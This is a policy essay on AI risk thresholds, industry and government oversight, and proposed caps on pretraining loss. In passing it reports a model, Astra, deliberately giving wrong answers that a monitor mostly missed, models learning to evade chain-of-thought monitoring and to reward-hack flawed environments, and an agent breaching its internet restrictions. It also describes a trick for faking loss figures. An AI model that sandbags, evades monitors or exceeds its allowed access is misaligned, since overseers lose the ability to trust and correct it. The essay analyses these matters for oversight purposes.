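In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing AI models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison works best for the evidence. A capability evaluation is a kind of surrogate measure. It uses success against a simulated network to stand in for real-world harm, and nobody has established how well one predicts the other. AI release decisions are therefore closer to the aducanumab case than to the approval of a generic drug, and shared tests are likely to leave more disagreement than one would expect from the 98% figure.

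Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a regulatory threshold is feasible for cyberattacks because tests can show relatively objectively whether a model exploits a flaw. That is a good reason to expect agreement about what a model can do. But the plaque measurements were also objective, and the FDA and EMA disagreed about what to conclude from them.

The comparison with drug regulators is weaker because AI developers have a financial stake in their own release decisions. Companies pay the FDA to review their applications, but the fee doesn't depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. An AI developer usually earns more if it releases a model. The equivalent in medicine would be to let Biogen decide whether its own trials justified selling aducanumab. Commercial pressure might even make AI developers agree more often than drug regulators do, but only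 because they would all choose to release.

A drug regulator's refusal also binds the company. Biogen could not market aducanumab in the European Union without approval, even if it disagreed with the EMA's reasoning. By contrast, the executive order of June 2026 did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security objects that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

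The government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline that June without giving the explanation a drug company would get. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) opposes FDA-style approval for AI but argues that the government's informal approach may be worse. Outsiders did not know what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Kashoki and colleagues could work out why the FDA and EMA disagreed because both agencies publish their reasoning, but nobody could yet do the same for decisions about AI models.

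The most important difference between drugs and AI models is who bears the risk. After the FDA approved aducanumab, American patients and their doctors could decide whether to use it, while the EMA's refusal kept it off the European market. Each agency could apply its own risk tolerance to its own population. But a criminal can use a model released in the United States to attack a hospital in France, even though the hospital had no say in the release. Of the 21 cancer drug uses that Salcher-Konrad and colleagues studied, the FDA approved four that the EMA did not. If drugs crossed borders as easily as AI models do, the EMA's decisions on those four would not have protected Europeans.

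## Who should set the acceptable level of risk

Some people argue that a public body should set one acceptable level of risk for all developers, because an AI model can harm people far from where its developer released it.

### The argument for one public level

The argument rests on three factual claims: much of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders, who neither chose the model nor profit from it; developers differ in how much risk they accept; and for some dangers, a single release is enough to expose everyone. It also rests on the moral premise that a company should not be the only judge of how much danger strangers must bear. If all of this is right, someone who answers to the people at risk should set the level for all developers, instead of each developer setting its own.

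The most serious objection to the claim about harm is that outsiders also share in the benefits. A patient can be cured by a drug that AI helped discover without ever having bought the model. Drivers also put strangers at risk every day without asking them, but legislatures set the speed and alcohol limits, and a driver who feels safe at 150 km/h must still obey them. If outsiders stand to gain as well as lose, someone should weigh both on their behalf, and a developer is poorly placed to do this because it has its own stake in the decision.

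Showing that developers' tolerances differ is harder, because Alder and Birch might have the same limit and disagree only about the facts. A public limit would then change little. If the law set it at 1%, and Alder estimated a 3% chance of disaster from its model while Birch estimated 0.5% for an equivalent one, Birch could still legally release its model. A public limit therefore works only if someone outside the company also checks the estimates. But the moral premise doesn't depend on developers disagreeing. Even if they all accepted an 8% chance of disaster, the public might find that far too high.

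Developers can limit most harms after a release by taking a hosted model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or by tightening its filters when misuse appears. This works much less well for downloadable weights and contagious pathogens than for online fraud. The case for a publicly set level of acceptable risk is therefore strongest for disasters that are both severe and hard to reverse.

The same claim is also a problem for any national law, because if one careless developer is enough, a law that doesn't reach foreign developers may not protect anyone. In the earlier example of five developers who agreed on a 5% chance of disaster, there was a 97% chance that at least one would release. If a law stopped four of them, that chance would fall sharply to 50%, but the danger would still be large because the fifth could go ahead. Amodei, who wants American legislation, also wants the United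 States to coordinate with China on AI safety.

### Leaving the choice to each developer

Developers know their own models best. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

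Developers can also act quickly. According to InfoQ's Chinese edition (2026), OpenAI has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds after a manager decides to halt a task. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice in 2026, which few legislatures could have done.

Separate policies also allow trial and error. METR found that each developer's policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk, and companies have copied one another's better ideas. A law imposing Anthropic's 2023 policy on all developers would have kept in place the preset tests that Anthropic gave up a year later.

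These are good reasons to let developers run tests and estimate risks, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. No one can determine how many deaths a model's benefits would justify just by knowing how the model behaves.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) also warns that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Events in 2026 partly support this worry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

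### An industry body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ, 2026) traces the idea to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

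The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li Jia (李佳, 2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. They now hope to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

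SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and explain how companies should meet their existing voluntary commitments. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. In September its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, as CAISI already does. Most of these tasks concern evidence, as the common rules for drug trials do. This work could make developers' findings easier to compare while each developer kept its own risk tolerance.

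SAFA could go further and set a common level of acceptable risk. It would have the developers' expertise and could probably move faster than a legislature. But a voluntary body has trouble binding the companies that most need a limit. If SAFA set the limit at 1%, Alder could join without changing its own limit, while Birch, which accepts 5%, would have good reason to stay out. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round of evaluations.

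FINRA doesn't have this problem, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei has used bank supervision as a model for outside evaluators at AI companies.

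Companies can also use safety standards against competitors. Before the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private association whose fire safety code many governments adopted as law. The recruits joined to vote against approving plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The court ruled that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust liability. Some people in the AI industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

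The companies' motives are mixed at best. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both were preparing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

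Antitrust law could also limit what SAFA does. American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Agreeing on how to test models should raise few problems, but a joint promise to hold models back looks more like an agreement to restrict supply. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more willing to accept a narrow limit on dangerous models, and government supervision would probably lower the legal risk. The companies would find a common limit harder to defend if they went ahead without that supervision.

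### A government regulator

A government can claim to act for the people at risk, and it can punish a developer that ignores a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to define acceptable risk, and better incentives, because society bears much of the harm. Regulators can also consult the public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it set safety goals for power plants in the 1980s.

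This legitimacy is limited because the US government answers to American voters, not to people abroad whom an attacker might target with an American model. It also depends on the government explaining its decisions, and the administration gave no reasons when it forced Fable 5 offline in June.

Governments are often slow to act. In December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, bills that would let the US government block dangerous models were still before Congress. Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, particularly in a field with few experts. SAFA's founders have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about running it. Two people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but a regulator that hires from the industry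 may come to share its assumptions.

A regulator's mistakes also apply to every developer at once, and how much that matters depends on the type of mistake. Suppose that any decision-maker, public or private, misjudges a model 20% of the time. If five developers with equally dangerous models decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one wrongly releases its model, compared with 20% for a single regulator. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse. But if the models are safe and useful, the chance that all five developers wrongly withhold them is only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, compared with 20% for a regulator.

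Central control is safer when one release can do most of the damage, but its drawbacks are greater when one release would bring most of the benefit. For severe and irreversible disasters, the arguments favour having developers estimate the risk, outsiders check the estimate, and a public body set the limit. For lesser harms, leaving developers free to experiment makes more sense.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

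Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use such a limit. A regulator, or failing that a company, first sets a risk threshold. Experts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm. They use it to estimate the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers base their decisions mainly on this threshold rather than on the risk estimate.

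For example, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. As in the earlier example, 200 people with basic training attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most

0.0001 ÷ 200 = 0.0000005,

or 1 in 2 million. The model in that example added 0.018 successful attacks a year, which is 180 times the limit. To release it, the developer would need safeguards that prevented about 99.4% of the added attacks. Experts would also have to estimate which laboratory test result corresponds to a gain of 1 in 2 million, and set the capability threshold there.

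The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 20 people attempted an attack each year, the model could add ten times as much to each person's chance of succeeding. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

Nuclear regulators already use numerical limits. In Britain, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between the two, a plant may run, but its operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

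These figures would be far too loose for AI. They limit the risk to each person living near a plant, and few people do, whereas a model could put almost everyone at risk. If each of the world's 8 billion people faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of AI each year, about 800,000 people would die in an average year. Even at 1 in a million, the average would be 8,000.

Regulators also set limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but these vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit on transporting dangerous substances under which a yearly chance of 1 in a million is acceptable, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels under which 1 in a billion is unacceptable. Having a public authority set the level therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer, and copying another industry's limit would mean choosing between very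 different figures.

Some limits become impossible to check when the possible disaster is very large. Dutch nuclear regulators cap the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people at 10⁻⁵/*N*². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 trillion for 100,000 deaths. Engineers can sometimes support very small figures with data on how often each part of a plant fails. AI developers have no comparable data, and attackers look for the failures that testers missed.

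A regulator would also have to decide what the limit covers, since a limit on each release does not cap the total risk. American regulators once set separate limits for three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced them with one combined limit. The limit would also need a time period. A terrorist might need several years to build a weapon, so a limit covering only one year could leave out the attack.

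A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one can easily steer the total. This helps against deliberate bias but not against optimism that all the experts share. If an attack takes five steps and each expert's estimate of the chance of success at one step is half what it should be, the errors multiply and the final estimate is 32 times too low.

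### What current rules fix

Existing laws and agreements mostly require developers to have a process, and leave the acceptable level of risk to them.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Which severe risks to assess; a duty to define risk tiers and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Where to set the tiers and what counts as acceptable, with a justification |
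| California's SB 53 | A definition of catastrophic risk; a duty to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The thresholds, the safeguards and the decision to release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Much the same |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | The acceptable level of risk, and whether to comply at all |

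The European code comes closest to regulating acceptable risk. A company that signs it must explain why it considers a risk acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainty. Regulators can then challenge that explanation, but two companies could still justify different levels of risk.

SB 53 sets the severity part of a risk threshold but not the maximum probability. It defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of such an incident and one that accepts 0.01% could both comply. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That would have let a court judge how much risk was acceptable, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

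The White House accord is the weakest of the four. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and the text says that legislation may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

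The governments' pledge in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds was more ambitious, but it achieved little. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none, and the United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement. The companies did much of what they had promised in Seoul by publishing frameworks, but the governments never set a common level of acceptable risk that those frameworks could have used.

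### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

Amodei wants the law to go further. In June 2026, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and proposed that the government block or reverse releases that failed high safety standards. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that most of what the system would need, including definitions of thresholds, did not yet exist.

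Amodei's essay of 30 November extended the proposed government power over releases to cover training as well. Parekh (2026) explains the proposal in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could then stop a release or an internal training run. A qualified agency would apply capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

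The proposal closely follows the argument for a publicly set level of risk. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that abandons safety can endanger the public even if most are careful. The proposal is also meant to address the dangers of government control. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

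Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz agrees with both points. If the federal limit allowed too much risk, a state could set a stricter one, and a careless company might still have to pay for the harm it caused.

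David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules to protect it from competition. According to InfoQ, Sacks objected to a sample bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, but Sacks said today's leading models used about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Sacks also said the bill counted later training towards the total, so a start-up that adapted a downloadable model could face the full set of duties, including audits and outside evaluators.

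Large companies can afford such costs much more easily. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $100 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. A rule meant to make the leading developers safer could leave them with fewer competitors.

Anthropic's June proposal would exempt the start-up in Sacks's example. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal used the same figure of 10²⁵ operations but covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Sacks's post doesn't mention these conditions. If the sample bill includes them, most of the objection about small companies fails. If it doesn't, Sacks is right that the bill reaches well beyond the frontier.

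Either way, the criticism is mainly about which companies a law should cover. It doesn't show that developers should set the acceptable level of risk themselves. Sacks praised the White House accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But the accord lets those companies, including the one he accuses of acting in its own interest, decide how much risk is acceptable.

Amodei's plan will be difficult to enact. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but a bill would normally need Trump's signature. Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and wants AI companies to police themselves.

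## Proposals for a common limit on capability

With new federal law uncertain, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss limits that developers could adopt among themselves. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work with other developers on shared standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicts that developers will find it hard to agree on one.

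A common limit is a level of capability that several developers agree not to pass until they have met a stated safety condition. It needs a shared measure, a level on that measure, a condition for passing that level, and someone to check compliance. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, agree to stop training at a score of 100 until their monitoring systems catch 95% of planted misbehaviour. If each company writes its own test, Birch's 100 may be equivalent to Alder's 120. If they never set a level, each can say it is still below the limit. Without the condition, the limit is a permanent ban or a pause that either company can end when it likes. If nobody checks, Birch can train to 110 and report 99.

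### A limit on training as well as release

Most of the decisions discussed so far were about whether to release a finished model. A limit on capability would apply earlier, because a developer would have to stop training before its model passed the limit, even if it did not plan to release the model.

Models can do harm before release, when a rule about release would not yet apply to them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after several security incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In one incident, an agent training on search tasks exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

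Companies also have models well ahead of the ones they sell. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a chart Anthropic published in December includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), is most concerned about "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build their own successors and people lose control of the process. That could happen entirely inside a company.

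### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after this stage, before reinforcement learning.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it rises as *p* falls. Suppose two models read the same four tokens.

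| Token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 1.15 | | 0.63 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. The perplexity is 3.16 for model A and 1.87 for model B, so model A's uncertainty is about that of a choice among three equally likely tokens, and model B's is about that of a choice between two. Since loss determines perplexity and vice versa, a limit on loss is also a limit on perplexity. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

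A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a computer can store likely tokens in fewer bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large dataset. Pachocki considers progress on compression the main way surprising new abilities emerge.

### Pachocki's proposal

In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this left open how to measure their speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an answer on 22 November. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal source code that the company had kept out of training.

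| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The middle columns convert each loss to a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. That probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a model that could solve open problems in mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

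This unpredictability is the best argument for Pachocki's measure. A capability threshold covers only dangers that someone has thought to describe. Pachocki writes of the abilities he expects at 0.68–0.70 that "we may not be testing for them today", and a limit on loss would apply to them even without tests. But the same unpredictability makes the limit hard to set. Koessler and colleagues want experts to work backwards from an acceptable risk to a level of ability, but nobody can do that for a loss of 0.70 without knowing what a model could do at that loss.

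Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They could agree on the next limit only after reaching a concrete milestone. He expects surprises in the 0.68–0.70 range, which would make it a natural place to stop, but he has not proposed that range or any other value as the first limit. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

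### The monitoring milestone

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors like the one that read Astra's reasoning. OpenAI has relied heavily on these monitors, but in September Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that they were becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise these messages, and doing so may teach a model to watch what it writes. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do much more without writing any reasoning down.

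As its loss falls, a model can solve harder problems in ways that a chain-of-thought monitor cannot read. Loss is therefore a more sensible trigger for a monitoring requirement than it might first appear, because it tracks the improvement that today's monitors are worst at following.

The milestone is still vague. OpenAI's current monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. "A successor" could describe a monitor that catches 50% of them, which would already be much better, or one that catches 95%. Developers would have to agree on the test and the pass mark beforehand, because a company waiting at the limit would have a strong incentive to accept the weaker monitor.

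In a comment on David Manheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that any milestone is within reach. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict condition for resuming would turn the first limit into a very long pause. That may be the correct outcome, but developers might not agree to the limit if they expected such a pause.

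### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But Kaplan objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

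His main evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI probably built both on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones, in which case nearly all of the difference came from later training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

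Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's scores because most of the benchmarks behind them are internal. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's public one, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The exact gap of 15.5 points is therefore somewhat uncertain, but its direction is much more certain, since reinforcement learning set o1 and o3 apart from GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best scores on the public index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

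OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on loss alone, set slightly below GPT-4's, would have allowed most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's pretraining almost three years later, so OpenAI made nearly all of that progress in other ways. But pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a large drop in loss by GPT-6.2, so the same kind of limit would probably restrict OpenAI more in 2027 than it would have in 2024.

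Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements other than perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Kaplan's figures show that the other measurements are essential.

### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan also predicts that if developers cap only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model practises in many artificial environments that score its work. If an environment has a flaw, the model can earn a high score by cheating, and training rewards the cheating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

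Earlier research makes the concern more serious. According to a commentary on Sina Finance, Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Pachocki similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that a model that seems well aligned after pretraining can learn to bend its principles if training pushes it hard enough towards difficult goals.

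Reinforcement learning has one advantage for safety because models often use the abilities it gives them by reasoning in writing. Pachocki's original case for chain-of-thought monitoring was that people could read this reasoning. A shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning might therefore give monitors more to read but also increase models' incentive to mislead them. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Kaplan's prediction that companies would shift their effort is easier to accept, because a developer that can no longer improve its models in one way will try another.

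A cap on the models developers train would also leave them free to keep improving their methods. If researchers found ways to get three times as much from the same computers during a year-long limit, each company could then train as though its data centres had tripled in size. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises this problem too, and Stein-Perlman adds that a rival who stole the new methods could end the slowdown at once.

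### Getting the same number from every company

Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI could correspond to 0.60 or 0.80 at Anthropic. Both have good reason to use private code, because a model may have seen public text during training and would then predict it too well.

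Tokenizers create another difference. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and companies split the same words differently. Suppose two models predict a 5,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company's tokenizer divides the file into 1,250 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,600. The average losses are then

1,200 ÷ 1,250 = 0.96 and 1,200 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75.

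Under a limit of 0.80, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, even though their models are equally good at prediction. Manheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

Developers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which gives 0.24 for both models. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that OpenAI's wording leaves room for an adjustment, but objects that other companies should not have to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures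 may not correct for the change.

Dividing by bytes does not solve the problem of separate test files. To solve it, an outside body could write or collect text that no developer has seen, keep it secret, and run every company's pretrained models on it. The body would also have to choose the kind of text. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's code test may exaggerate recent progress, because newer models train on more code. He also suggested that the shape of the curve could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

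Even with a common test, a developer could cheat by making its model's loss look worse than it is, although companies normally want good scores. It could train the model to reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token at every step. Each correct token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model at 0.69 would appear to be at 0.795. When customers use the model, the developer could block the meaningless token and recover the original predictions in full.

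Kaplan likewise thinks companies could easily raise their measured loss. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. It would probably also be harder for the model itself to manipulate. A trained model can deliberately fail a test of its abilities, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to, but a pretrained model has not yet had the later training in which models usually learn to pursue goals. The main risk with loss is therefore a dishonest developer, and an inspector with access to the model could detect the meaningless-token trick.

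### How much a cap would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov, then at the AI safety research group Aether, tried to measure how much models improve when loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on text from after its training data ended, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted the equation

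score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date,

where the score comes from Epoch AI's public index. The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over a similar period, the best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so models with a fixed loss improved 6.9 ÷ 13.3, or 52%, as fast. The 95% interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%.

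If the result applied to the leading companies, capping loss would slow progress by at most about half. In eighteen months, models would gain about 10 points instead of 20. Ivanov does not consider this a decisive objection, since slowing progress by half may be better than doing nothing and could even be the right amount.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and mixed text, which weakens Ord's objection to the code test. But 19 models is a small sample, and the estimate changes more when Ivanov uses models from only one company. He also warns that the trend may not hold for closed models.

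A real cap would change the trend as well. Companies in the sample could improve both pretraining and later training. Under a cap they would move money and researchers into later training, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. But in the equation, later training is assumed to add the same amount every year for any pretrained model. If each pretrained model can support only so much reinforcement learning, the gains would shrink after a few years under the same cap. Some open models may also have improved by learning from the answers of stronger closed ones, which would happen less if the cap applied to closed models too.

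Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap computing power, or to require delays before companies deploy new models. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and capping it could also slow the research that a cap on loss leaves alone. But the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less (as 机器之心 reported). A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would not have restricted them. A limit on all the computing a company uses for research would be harder to avoid, though it would also restrict safety work unless the rules exempted it.

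### Altman and Brockman's two principles

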